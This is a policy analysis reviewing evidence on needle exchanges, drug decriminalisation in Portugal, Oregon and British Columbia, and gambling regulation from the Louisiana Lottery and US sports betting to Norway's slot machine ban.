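In the 1990s, studies in Montreal and Vancouver found that drug injectors who used needle exchanges were more likely to catch HIV than those who did not. *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* (Fernandes, Cary and colleagues, 2017), an overview of 13 systematic reviews, gives several explanations. Many participants injected cocaine, which people inject more often than heroin, and the early exchanges limited how many needles each person could take. Pharmacies also sold clean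 needles, so the exchanges may have attracted mainly the most marginal users. After the two cities expanded their exchanges and allowed unlimited needles, later studies found either no extra risk or a fall in HIV.

The best summary of the evidence on HIV is *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (Aspinall et al., 2014). It pooled ten studies and found that people who used exchanges had about a third less risk of HIV than those who used them less or not at all (a ratio of 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 1.01). The interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect. In the higher-quality studies, the reduction was more than half (a ratio of 0.42, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.81). This is encouraging, because if poor methods had produced the effect, one would expect it to be smaller in the better studies.

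The evidence on hepatitis C is weaker. Platt and colleagues found 28 studies, none of them a randomised trial, with 1,817 new infections between them. They judged 17 to be at serious risk of bias and seven at critical risk. They also looked at opioid substitution therapy, in which patients take a drug such as methadone by mouth and so inject less often. The figures below compare the risk of catching hepatitis C among people who used these services with the risk among people who used them little or not at all.

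| Service | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution therapy | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| High use of needle programmes, all regions | 0.79 | 0.39 to 1.61 |
| High use of needle programmes, Europe only | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.62 |
| Both services together | 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.89 |

The worldwide figure is so uncertain that needle programmes alone could plausibly have cut or increased hepatitis C by more than half. The figure for Europe is much better, perhaps because of how researchers measured use. According to *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks*, from Platt's university, LSHTM, European studies tended to count people who had a sterile syringe for every injection, while North American studies often counted how regularly people visited an exchange. Someone who visits every week but injects five times a day may still run out of clean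 needles.

Substitution therapy has stronger evidence of preventing hepatitis C than needle programmes do. Needle programmes seem to work best alongside it and when they supply enough needles. Hepatitis C spreads more easily than HIV and through more of the injecting equipment, so supplying only needles leaves some routes of transmission open.

Needle exchange mostly makes each injection safer. The evidence, including the Institute of Medicine's 1995 conclusion, gives little support to opponents' fear that free needles would lead people to inject more. A later review from the same body, summarised by Fernandes and colleagues, found five studies of how often people injected, of which one found a decrease and four found no difference.

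### Wide adoption and narrow funding

In March 2024, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which sets international drug policy, explicitly recognised harm reduction for the first time, in a resolution on preventing overdoses. Harm Reduction International's *The Global State of Harm Reduction* (2025) lists 112 countries that supported harm reduction in national policy documents by late 2025, four more than the year before. It also lists 93 countries with a needle programme and 95 with substitution therapy.

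These totals include any country with at least one programme, however small. Fontaine, Day and colleagues estimate in *Addressing policy barriers to scaling up needle and syringe programmes* (2026) that only 2% of people who inject drugs live in countries where needle programmes have high coverage. Only 11 countries provide needles in at least one prison. Donors had never paid for much wider coverage. In 2022, funding for harm reduction in low- and middle-income countries met 6% of the need.

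In January 2025, the US government abruptly halted its foreign aid. It later restored some of the money but stopped most of it indefinitely. The United States had been the second-largest donor to harm reduction, after the Global Fund, an international body that pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and it was also the Global Fund's largest contributor. Programmes that seemed to have two donors therefore depended heavily on one government.

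In South Africa, two substitution therapy sites closed, which cut off methadone for almost 5,000 people. Nigeria lost needle programmes in at least three states. Uganda was left with one working site for needles and substitution therapy, but it still counts as a country that provides both. The Global Fund protected existing services by cancelling or delaying new ones, including in Ghana and Nepal. Nobody has yet counted the resulting infections, but a model cited by Harm Reduction International predicts 3,739 extra HIV infections and 6,770 extra hepatitis C infections over a year, increases of about 8% each among people who inject drugs.

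Surveys suggest that the damage continued into 2026. *The Human Cost of Policy Shifts* (2026), by INPUD, an international network of people who use drugs, compares 101 responses from 2025 with 149 from May 2026. The share of respondents reporting disrupted needle services rose from 23% to 31%, and the share whose organisations had dismissed staff rose from 23% to 39%. Respondents chose to take part, and only about a third of the 2026 group said they had answered the first survey, so some of the change may reflect who replied. INPUD also says needle programmes reduce hepatitis C infection by 76%, which matches the Cochrane figure for Europe alone.

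Services with domestic funding held up much better. Needle and methadone services continued almost without interruption in Moldova and in Mauritius, where the government pays for 80% of the HIV response. In South Africa, a programme funded by the city of Tshwane took on nearly half of the country's harm reduction services, although its staff burned out. Community involvement in official spending decisions seems to have helped less. INPUD found that service closures were about as common among organisations whose communities took part in those decisions (19%) as among the others (17%). In *From evidence to essential services* (2026), the World Health Organization urges governments to pay for needle programmes themselves.

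The US government has also turned against harm reduction at home. By 2025, Oregon and British Columbia had retreated from decriminalising drug possession. In July of that year, President Trump issued an executive order that threatened harm reduction services with funding cuts and with civil and criminal penalties. The long federal ban on funding American exchanges forced them to find state, city and private money, which gives them some protection from the cuts but would not protect their staff from prosecution.

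## Drug decriminalisation: Portugal, Oregon and British Columbia

Needle exchanges outlasted more ambitious reforms partly because they don't change the law on drug possession, whereas decriminalisation does. Portugal ended criminal penalties for possessing drugs for personal use in 2001, Oregon in 2021 and the Canadian province of British Columbia in 2023. Portugal's law has lasted 25 years, but Oregon made possession a crime again after about three and a half years and British Columbia after three. In Oregon and British Columbia, the public argument centred on overdose deaths, though decriminalisation probably had little effect on them.

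### How each scheme worked

In Portugal, police who find someone carrying up to about ten days' supply of a drug send that person to a regional commission, whose members come from fields such as law, health and social work. They ask about the person's drug use and can impose a fine, but they try to connect people who have a drug problem with treatment, and someone who accepts it can avoid the fine. Portugal spent about two years planning decriminalisation and building up treatment before the law took effect, according to Scientific American's *Decriminalization Wasn't the Real Culprit in Oregon's Overdose Death Spike*.

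Oregon moved much faster. Voters passed Measure 110 in November 2020, and it took effect the following February. Police then wrote $100 tickets for possessing small amounts of heroin, methamphetamine or fentanyl. People could get the fine cancelled by calling a telephone line for a health screening, but the law set no further penalty for those who neither paid nor called. *First Oregon, now B.C.*, a 2024 news article, describes low use of treatment services, which were still expanding.

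Measure 110 also set aside more than $300 million for services, but most of the money arrived about 18 months after the penalties ended. Oregon had ranked last among the states for access to addiction treatment in a 2020 national survey. Todd Korthuis, head of addiction medicine at Oregon Health & Science University, told Scientific American that the money went mainly to harm-reduction and community groups. These groups can reach people who are not looking for treatment, but many people who wanted treatment still could not get it.

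British Columbia did not even ticket people for possessing small amounts of drugs. Canada's drug laws are federal, so the province needed an exemption from Health Canada, the national health department, which granted one for three years. From January 31, 2023, adults could carry up to 2.5 grams of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine or MDMA, and police were not supposed to arrest them, charge them or take the drugs. Officers offered information about services to people who asked. *B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026), an article on a news site for Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, summarises a commentary by Alexis Crabtree and Alissa Greer that contrasts this with Portugal. They wrote that the province had removed the penalties without building a structured route into care, and may have removed a barrier to services without making sure the services existed.

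The province paid for 24 outreach workers, who made about 30,000 connections with people over the three years, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Decriminalization Data Report to Health Canada* (2026). But outreach workers have to find people, whereas police in Portugal send people to a commission. The number of British Columbians taking substitution medicines such as methadone peaked in 2023 and then fell.

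In Portugal, drug deaths and new HIV diagnoses fell significantly in the five years after the law changed, and a statistical analysis by Félix and colleagues linked decriminalisation to fewer drug offences and fewer overdose deaths. Because Portugal expanded treatment at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from removing the penalties. The country later cut the programme's funding, and opioid use and deaths then rose while the law stayed the same. This is consistent with the programme's services having caused much of the early improvement, but does not prove it.

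### Fentanyl and the deaths in Oregon

Overdose deaths in Oregon rose by 41% within a year of Measure 110 taking effect, compared with 13% nationally. An early study by the economist Noah Spencer attributed 182 additional deaths in 2021 to the law, an increase of 23%. Another study, by Joshi and colleagues, used more detailed death records and found no effect.

Neither study fully accounted for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. It took over the illegal drug supply of American states at different times, starting in New England around 2014 and moving west. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) used police drug seizures to date its arrival in each state. In Oregon the sharpest change came in the first half of 2021, when decriminalisation also began. A simple comparison therefore sets Oregon's worst period against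 states that had gone through theirs several years earlier.

To correct for this, the researchers used a kind of synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened in a place without the policy. Their data can be laid out as a grid with a row for each state, a column for each half-year from 2008 to 2022, and the overdose death rate in each cell. They blanked out Oregon's cells after the law and estimated them from Oregon's own past and the pattern in 48 other states. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between Oregon's actual death rate and the estimated one.

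Without fentanyl in the model, Oregon had 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than predicted (standard error 0.47). Adding fentanyl's share of each state's drug seizures changed the estimate to 0.51 fewer deaths (standard error 0.61), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The plausible range over two years was from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more. Adding fentanyl to Spencer's own model reduced his estimated effect by more than half, and it was no longer statistically significant.

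Neighbouring Washington offers a rough comparison. Its supreme court struck down the state's drug possession law in February 2021, and legislators made possession a crime again that July. Deaths then rose faster, though they should have levelled off if decriminalisation had been driving them. Keith Humphreys, a psychologist who studies addiction policy at Stanford, thinks little can be concluded from this because Washington's experiment was so short and unusual.

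Humphreys's more serious objection is that the spread of fentanyl may itself have depended on policy. Open-air drug markets appeared in Oregon during these years, and decriminalisation might have made fentanyl easier to get there. If it did, adjusting for fentanyl removes part of the harm the law caused, and the finding of no effect is partly an artefact of the method.

Zoorob and colleagues considered this possibility and pointed out that fentanyl surged in all four states bordering Oregon at about the same time. California, Idaho and Nevada had not decriminalised drugs, so fentanyl would almost certainly have reached Oregon anyway. This is good evidence about when fentanyl arrived but weaker evidence about how many people then used it. Brandon del Pozo, the study's senior author and a former police chief, agrees that Measure 110 made it harder to break up the markets, but doubts that policing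 could have slowed fentanyl much. The seizure data are also imperfect, because Oregon's police had less reason to seize small amounts after February 2021, which may have changed the mix of drugs that reached the laboratories.

One of the study's funders, Arnold Ventures, had supported the campaign for Measure 110, although del Pozo says it had no part in the analysis. The study mainly covers the months before the treatment money arrived, so it is decent evidence that removing penalties did not cause Oregon's surge in deaths, but it cannot show what effect the full measure would have had with services in place.

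### Arrests and deaths in British Columbia

The best evidence on British Columbia comes from a controlled study published in 2026 in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* (senior author Daniel Myran). It compared monthly rates in the province with those in the rest of Canada from August 2020 to March 2025. The period after May 2024 should be considered separately, because the province had by then recriminalised possession in most public places. The monthly averages below come from incident counts in *B.C. Decriminalization Results*.

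| | Before the pilot (30 months) | Full pilot (15 months) | After May 2024 (11 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession incidents recorded by police, per month | 625 | 188 | 306 |
| Drug deaths per 100,000 people aged 12 and over, per month | 4.05 | 4.27 | 3.37 |

Possession incidents fell by about 70%, but they had already been falling before 2023. Compared with that earlier trend, the drop was 39%. After British Columbia restored the penalties in public places, incidents rose by 68%.

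During the pilot, British Columbia's drug death rate was 19% below its earlier trend, while Ontario's was 25% below with no change in its drug laws. Neither drop was statistically significant, and British Columbia's did not differ significantly from the changes in Ontario or Alberta. Deaths in British Columbia fell further after May 2024, again in step with the rest of the country. The researchers think changes in the drug supply are the more likely cause.

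An earlier study by Myran's group, which Dalhousie University (2025) summarised, found an immediate 57% drop in possession incidents and no change in trafficking incidents, which the pilot did not cover. *Evaluation of decriminalizing small amounts of illicit drugs in Victoria, BC* (Kuzma-Hunt, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that police in the provincial capital made fewer small seizures and that the average weight of seizures rose. This may mean that officers were paying less attention to people carrying drugs for their own use.

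Police records may miss some drug seizures. Vancouver's police reported none below 2.5 grams between February and October 2023, but Simon Fraser University's *Reports of drug seizures by police rose during first year of decriminalization* (2026) describes a survey of 490 people in a long-running study of drug injectors. Before the pilot, between 0.8% and 2.1% of participants in any quarter said police had taken their drugs without arresting them. During the pilot, the range was 1.1% to 4.1%. The numbers are small, and the survey counted seizures of any size, so some may have been legal. People who reported a seizure were about three times as likely to report a non-fatal overdose. Kanna Hayashi, one of the researchers, suggests that people who lose their drugs rush to replace them from sources they do not know.

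Fewer arrests matter even if deaths stay the same. Garth Mullins, a Vancouver campaigner who initially backed the pilot, told AFP that police first arrested him for possession at 19 and that such an arrest "changes your life". He also described people who serve what amounts to a life sentence, three months at a time (*'It wasn't working'*, AFP report carried by PhilSTAR Life, 2026).

### The study that found more hospital admissions

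Nguyen, Mital and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses*, which studied two British Columbia policies together. Since March 2020, under a policy the province calls safer supply, doctors and nurse practitioners had been allowed to prescribe opioids such as hydromorphone to people at risk of overdose, so that they would depend less on street drugs. The province added decriminalisation in 2023.

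The researchers used synthetic difference-in-differences, weighting six other provinces so that their combination closely tracked British Columbia before 2020, and then compared how the two diverged. Under safer supply alone, British Columbia had 1.66 more opioid hospitalisations per 100,000 people each quarter than expected from the comparison, a 33% increase on its rate in late 2019. With decriminalisation added, the increase was 2.94, or 58%. The researchers found no clear change in deaths under either policy, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

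More than half of the 58% increase in hospitalisations came before decriminalisation began, so headlines citing that figure overstate the policy's effect. Decriminalisation itself added 1.27 hospitalisations per 100,000 (confidence interval 0.05 to 2.50), which was barely statistically significant. The increase was no longer significant when the researchers excluded Ontario and New Brunswick, which had run small safer-supply programmes of their own, but they found a similar increase when they used only data from after safer supply began.

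This conflicts with the 2025 study by Myran's group. Bruyère, a research institute in Ottawa, reports that the group found no significant change in hospitalisations or deaths during the pilot's first year, compared with either the two years before or the rest of Canada. The studies used different comparison groups and methods, and with only a year of data, chance could have affected both results. Hospitalisations could also rise without any increase in overdoses if less fear of the police led more people to get help after an overdose. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, but also suggest that decriminalisation may have made it easier to resell prescribed opioids.

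The disagreement over safer supply may be partly due to researchers studying different people. Slaunwhite and colleagues found that people who received the prescriptions were less likely to die than similar people who did not. Nguyen and colleagues studied the whole population, including anyone who bought resold pills. Both could be right if the pills protected patients but harmed some of the people who bought them second-hand.

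None of these studies of Oregon or British Columbia found that decriminalisation clearly raised or lowered deaths, except Spencer's, which did not account for fentanyl.

### Promises about deaths

Supporters had led the public to expect much more. British Columbia's chief public health officer, Bonnie Henry, called the exemption "a vital step to keeping people alive". Fischer, Jutras-Aswad and colleagues note that its promoters described it as a "tool to end the overdose crisis". The researchers still regard decriminalisation as an essential reform, but want its advocates to be realistic about it.

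Officially, the province had the more modest aims of fewer police encounters, less stigma and more contact with services, and it expected health outcomes only in the medium to long term. It also said progress would depend on other investments in health care, according to *Examining opioid agonist treatment (OAT) site operations and early signals of change*, a study of clinics during the pilot's first year. Filter's *A Year Into BC Drug Decrim, Opposing Narratives Clash* reports that harm reduction advocates had always argued that decriminalisation alone would not reduce deaths.

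These qualifications dropped out of the political debate. British Columbia recorded 2,511 suspected drug deaths in 2023, then a record and 5% more than in 2022. Opponents used the figure against the pilot and harm reduction in general. When the health minister, Josie Osborne, announced in January 2026 that the province would not ask to renew the exemption, she said it "hasn't delivered the results we hoped for", but admitted that it was hard to attribute changes to the pilot.

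Humphreys made a similar point about Oregon. He doubted that the new research would change many minds, because campaigners had not promoted Measure 110 by arguing that it "shouldn't make things much worse". Legislators in other states told him they did not want to end up like Oregon. Haven Wheelock, who led the ballot campaign and runs a needle exchange, told Scientific American that she would now take more time to get it right, although she hated saying so because people were dying and going to jail in the meantime.

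Myran thinks the mistake was to promise major health benefits as well as criminal justice benefits, because officials who promise too much lose the public's trust. Billy Sunday had similarly promised that Prohibition would empty the prisons. A promise about deaths was especially risky for decriminalisation because officials publish the number every month, and it depended mostly on what dealers were putting in the drugs. A promise to cut arrests would have been easy to keep, but it might not have won the statewide vote that Oregon's campaigners needed.

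### Complaints about the streets

Many voters were angry about people using drugs in parks, at bus stops and outside shops. Oregon police said decriminalisation had left them less able to deal with this. In British Columbia, similar complaints led the provincial government to ask Health Canada to change the exemption. From May 7, 2024, people could carry small amounts only in private homes, places where homeless people were legally sheltering, and certain clinics and supervised drug-use sites.

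It is unclear whether public drug use had increased. The BC Centre for Disease Control's *Decriminalization in B.C.* states that nobody systematically collected evidence on this. The Canadian Drug Policy Coalition's *Ignoring Its Own Data, B.C. Revives Criminalization* argues that opposition politicians used the policy as a scapegoat for wider problems and that news outlets amplified them. That may be largely true, but the lack of data also hurt the reformers, because neither they nor the government could show that the complaints were exaggerated. Counting people using drugs in a sample of parks before and after January 2023 would have been cheap compared with the outreach programme.

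Restoring the penalties harmed people with nowhere private to go. Drug Policy Facts' *Impact of Recriminalization of Drug Possession in British Columbia, Canada* quotes interviews in which drug users described an urgent need to "use and hide", often in alleys, stairwells or tents. Someone alone in a stairwell is much less likely to get naloxone in time to reverse an opioid overdose. Even so, overdose deaths across the province kept falling after May 2024, so any such effect was too small to show up in the total.

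### Elections and expiry dates

In Oregon and British Columbia, the parties that oversaw decriminalisation also ended it. Oregon's Democratic-majority legislature voted in March 2024 to make possession a crime again from that September. British Columbia's left-leaning New Democratic Party (NDP) government narrowed the exemption five months before the 2024 provincial election, which it barely won, and then let it expire.

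The legal form of each reform made it easy to reverse. Oregon's legislature could undo the ballot measure by majority vote, and British Columbia's exemption would expire on January 31, 2026 unless the province asked for more time. According to a study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Decriminalization and Recriminalization in British Columbia, Canada*, police representatives also heavily shaped the province's model, which later helped police turn it against the reform.

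The NDP lost the election of October 24, 2026, even though it had ended decriminalisation. *Where the Parties Stand on Drugs and Crime* (Gamage, 2026) describes how its main opponents, the Conservatives, also campaigned on street disorder. The Conservatives won a majority, and *What B.C.'s Conservative Win Means for the DTES* (2026), another article from the Downtown Eastside site, gives the preliminary count as 64 of 93 seats, against 27 for the NDP. Their leader, Lorne Doerkson, had promised to end safer supply, stop illegal drug use in publicly funded shelters and supportive housing, and expand mandatory treatment. The NDP had already gone part of the way on safer supply too. From December 2025, it required a health professional to watch most safer-supply patients take their medication.

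British Columbia recorded 109 drug deaths in May 2026, the fewest in a month since February 2020 and 55% below the 242 of December 2023, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. drug deaths hit lowest level since before pandemic* (2026). However, Johnson's *Why B.C. drug deaths are down as overdoses hit record-high* (2026) reported in July that overdoses had reached a record high. The low death figure came four months after possession became illegal again, but the decline had begun in 2024, under the exemption, so supporters and opponents of decriminalisation could each pick a date that seemed to support their case.

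*Doerkson's Mandate Letters Aim to Reverse NDP's Actions* (MacLeod, 2026) reported in November that the new government had told its ministers to scrap the province's drug policies, among others. *BC Shouldn't Pit Harm Reduction Against Treatment, Doctor Says* (Gamage, 2026) reported on December 2 that Doerkson had told the health minister, Ryan Peterson, to move funding to prevention and recovery. During the campaign, the Conservatives did not explain how patients who now receive safer supply would move to another service. The end of the pilot did not affect the distribution of sterile needles and pipes, which never depended on the exemption, but a shift in the health budget still could.

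## Gambling: national bans, their collapse, and limits on machines

Governments seldom profit from heroin, but they can profit from gambling by running lotteries or taxing bookmakers, and this has helped determine how long gambling bans last. By about 1910 the United States had outlawed nearly all gambling. States began to legalize it again in the 1930s, and since 1964 most have started their own lotteries. In a narrower ban, Norway outlawed slot machines in 2007 and later replaced them with machines that cap how much a player can lose.

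### The Louisiana Lottery

The Louisiana State Lottery Company started in 1868, when the state legislature gave a New York syndicate a 25-year charter in return for $40,000 a year. The deal also outlawed all other organised gambling in Louisiana, and many people assumed the company had bribed the legislators. For a time it ran the only legal lottery in the country and sold most of its tickets by post to people in other states.

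Those states had banned lotteries but had no power over the post. Congress did, and in 1890 it barred lottery tickets and advertisements from the mails. Two years later Louisiana's voters refused to renew the charter, although the company had offered the state $1.25 million a year. The company moved its drawings to Honduras and sent tickets into the United States with private express firms. In 1895 Congress made it a crime to carry lottery tickets from one state to another. Charles Champion, who was accused of shipping tickets from Texas to California, argued that Congress had no power to do this. In *Champion v. Ames* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled against him five to four, holding that the traffic in tickets was interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate.

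The federal government had to do little to enforce these laws. A national lottery had to use the post or the express companies, so officials only needed to watch those, whereas Prohibition later required them to find stills and bars all over the country. Each state remained in charge of gambling inside its own borders, and most had already banned it. Even Nevada closed its casinos in 1910, and by then little legal gambling remained apart from betting at a few racetracks.

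Nobody measured what the bans did to the amount of gambling. Illegal bookmakers and "numbers" games (private lotteries that took bets of a few cents) did good business for decades. But the country went nearly seventy years without a legal lottery, about five times as long as Prohibition lasted.

### How the states came back

States brought gambling back because they needed money. During the Depression, which also helped to end Prohibition, Nevada legalised casinos and a number of other states legalised betting on horses. In 1964 New Hampshire, which had neither a general sales tax nor an income tax, started a state lottery to help pay for its schools. Nearby states saw their residents crossing the border to buy tickets, and several soon set up their own lotteries. Congress exempted state lotteries from the old postal and interstate restrictions in 1975. Today 45 states run a lottery, and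 Americans spent $77.7 billion on lotteries in the 2018 fiscal year.

Sports betting took longer. In 1992 Congress passed the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, which stopped states from authorising bets on single games outside Nevada. New Jersey, which wanted sports betting for its struggling casinos and racetracks, fought the law for almost ten years against the big sports leagues. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), holding that Congress could regulate sports betting directly but could not order state legislatures to keep it illegal. The 1895 lottery law did not have this weakness because it banned the lottery trade itself. After the ruling, Congress could have banned sports betting directly but left the matter to the states.

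*A Bad Bet*, a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, says that 39 states have legal betting markets and that Americans bet $167 billion in them in a single year.

Tax revenue probably explains the legalisation of sports betting less well than it explains the lotteries. States collected nearly $3 billion from sports betting in 2024, according to *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. That is well under 1% of state tax revenue, whereas alcohol supplied about a third of federal revenue before Prohibition. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) also found that economic trends in a state did not predict when it would legalise online betting. It mentions changing local attitudes and competition from neighbouring states as other likely causes.

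The evidence for competition between states is quite good. A person only has to be inside a legal state when placing a bet, so people who live near the border can drive over. Liberty Street Economics looked at counties that still banned betting but were within fifteen miles of a legal state. Betting there rose about 15% as much as it did in the legal counties, and more people fell behind on their debts. A state that keeps its ban therefore suffers some of the harm but gets none of the tax, which gives it a reason to legalise even if it would have preferred that no state did.

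Once a state has legalised gambling, the revenue makes it harder to protect the people who lose most. A study by the gambling researcher Rachel Volberg, reported in Fortune, found that problem or at-risk gamblers make up 7% of Connecticut's residents but supply 71% of the revenue from its legal gambling. Rules that stopped these people from losing too much would cost the state a large part of its gambling income.

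### What online betting did to household finances

Because states legalised betting at different times, economists could compare households in states where it had just become legal with households in states where it had not. Baker and colleagues followed the bank and card transactions of 230,171 households through 26 legalisations of online betting between 2018 and 2023. Deposits with online bookmakers were close to zero before legalisation, then rose by about $25 per household per quarter, an average that includes households that did not bet. Households that bet deposited about $180 a quarter. About two-thirds of them deposited more than once, and the amounts grew over time.

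Households' net investments with stockbrokers fell by about 14% relative to households elsewhere. Supporters of legalisation had expected much of the money bet to come from illegal bookmakers or other entertainment, which should have left savings unchanged. Spending on lotteries and online poker did not fall, and spending on restaurants and cable television rose. The worst effects were on households already short of money, whose credit card balances rose by $368 relative to other households, about 8% of the average balance. In a later version, Baker and colleagues (2026) also find the effects concentrated among frequent bettors.

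The researchers also estimated that each dollar deposited with a bookmaker reduced investment by just under a dollar. This figure is less reliable because it uses the account holder's predicted sex to isolate the effect of betting, on the basis that men place about three-quarters of sports bets. That works only if nothing else changed men's investing differently from women's after legalisation, which is doubtful because many young men were also taking up share trading on their phones in those years.

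*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) found similar evidence in the credit records of about 4.4 million people. Three to four years after a state allowed online betting, the likelihood of bankruptcy was as much as 25–30% higher than before, and debts with collection agencies had risen by about 8% on average. The researchers' rough estimate is 30,000 extra bankruptcies a year. They found no significant rise in bankruptcy when they looked at all states with legal betting, including those that allowed it only in person.

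The published version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* estimates that average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after states legalised sports betting of any kind, and by about 12 points when states that already had in-person betting added online betting. The larger figure is hard to believe as an effect on new bettors alone. Liberty Street Economics estimates that only about 3% of people take up sports betting after legalisation, and each of them would have to lose 400 points, on a scale from 300 to 850, to lower the whole population's average by 12. A survey cited by Hollenbeck and colleagues found that 19% of Americans use betting apps, which would imply a loss of about 60 points each. Banks may also have become warier of everyone in those states, including people who never gamble. The paper's draft found that late credit card payments fell, while the published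 version found that they rose, so the details deserve less trust than the general direction.

The New York Fed's researchers used a different set of credit records and found a smaller effect. The share of people with a debt at least 90 days overdue rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7%. If new bettors accounted for the whole increase, their rate would have roughly doubled. Borrowers under 40 drove the rise.

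The gambling industry disputes these findings. Jennifer Shatley, who runs an industry association for responsible online gaming, told Fortune that the pandemic could have distorted the data. But the pandemic hit every state, so it would distort the comparison only if it had affected the legalising states differently. Hollenbeck and colleagues checked 13 welfare and pandemic relief policies and found one significant difference. Legalising states paid unemployment benefits for longer, which should have made their residents look better off. Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association pointed to earlier research that found no significant link between casinos and bankruptcy. But people have to travel to casinos, and the credit studies find most of the damage where people can bet on a phone.

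The evidence on other harms is thinner. According to Hollenbeck and colleagues, an early draft of *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling* (2025), by Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur, found that legal online betting increased calls to gambling helplines but had inconclusive results on suicide.

In 2025, 43% of American adults called legal sports betting bad for society, up from 34% in 2022, according to *Sensible sports betting* (2026), a report from AIBM, a think tank concerned with boys and men.

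### Prediction markets

Prediction markets have begun to undermine the remaining state bans on sports betting by offering sports contracts in states that have them. On Kalshi, one of the best-known markets, people buy contracts on future events. A contract might cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if a certain team wins, so the buyer has in effect bet 60 cents to win 40. Kalshi argues that its contracts are "swaps", a type of financial contract that federal law puts under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and that state gambling laws therefore do not apply. Kalshi has about 4 million active users, according to CBS News.

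The courts disagree about this argument. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit accepted it in April 2026 (Grigera Naón 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). By November three appeals courts had split two to one, and the Supreme Court had three petitions before it (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. The next day Utah's prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

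Ohio and 38 other states have urged the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's case against Kalshi, as have the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Californian tribe (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Some of these states may simply object to more gambling, but those that tax bookmakers have revenue to protect, and so does the tribe, which has a casino.

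In June, meanwhile, the CFTC published a proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), that included a definition of "gaming" and a rule on when a contract involves it. It approved the final rule on December 4, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). It has separately moved to write into its rules the view that it has "exclusive jurisdiction" over these markets, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. The CFTC is now using federal power to stop states from keeping out a national betting market, whereas in the 1890s Congress used its power over interstate trade to help states keep out a national lottery.

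### Norway's slot machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in places like grocery shops, shopping centres and bus stations, run by more than 100 private operators. As treatment services reported more people seeking help, the government decided to give its own gambling company, Norsk Tipping, a monopoly on the machines. The operators fought the monopoly through all three levels of the Norwegian courts and lost. From July 2006 the government also stopped the machines from taking banknotes, so people could only play with coins. At the end of June 2007 the machines were removed altogether.

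Norsk Tipping installed their replacement, Multix, mostly from 2009 onward. There were about a fifth as many machines as before, and nobody could use one without a personal card, which allowed the system to enforce a maximum loss. *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior* reports that players could also test themselves for signs of a gambling problem, set their own lower limits, or shut themselves out for at least 100 days.

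The table shows estimates from *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) of the share of Norwegians aged 15 or over who had gambled in the previous twelve months. The estimates are based on telephone surveys of 28,251 people.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines, later Multix | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
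| Bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino-type games and bingo | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Some people switched to other games. More women went to bingo halls, which still had machines much like the old ones, and slightly more people used foreign websites. But these increases were tiny compared with the fall in slot machine use.

Gambling losses followed a similar pattern. In 2005 Norwegians lost 11.7 billion kroner on gambling, about 45% of it (roughly 5.3 billion) on slot machines. By 2008 total losses had dropped to 7.9 billion. Even if former slot players caused all the growth in other games, they had moved less than a third of their old losses to those games, unless they were losing far more on foreign websites than these figures capture.

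Harm seems to have fallen too. Calls to the national helpline dropped from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. In a separate study of 1,293 former slot players, interviewed before and after the ban, participants gambled less overall and had fewer problems afterwards. This fits the "total consumption" theory, which comes from alcohol research and holds that harmful gambling rises and falls with total gambling.

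The evidence has weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people the survey tried to reach in June 2010 took part, and only 4% did in an identical survey in 2020. Gambling also declined in Sweden and Denmark, which had no such ban, although it rose in Finland. Engebø worked for the Norwegian Gaming Authority, which had commissioned the surveys. Still, the trend in other countries could not have produced a fall from 18.7% to 1.5%, and the helpline figures do not depend on the survey.

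The share of people with at least a moderate risk of problem gambling fell from 5.5% in 2005 to 3.0% in 2013, then rose to 4.5% in 2019. The surveys used different methods, so the exact figures are uncertain. Gambling on phones, which the slot machine ban did not cover, probably caused the rise.

The government responded to online gambling with harm reduction from the start. In 2014 Norsk Tipping began offering online casino games with compulsory loss limits, hoping to attract Norwegians who used foreign sites. Engebø and colleagues think this partly worked, because the share of people using foreign sites stayed almost flat even though those sites advertised heavily on television. But the share playing online casino-type games more than tripled. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, as it did across Europe, but the state's games may well have brought in people who would not otherwise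 have played.

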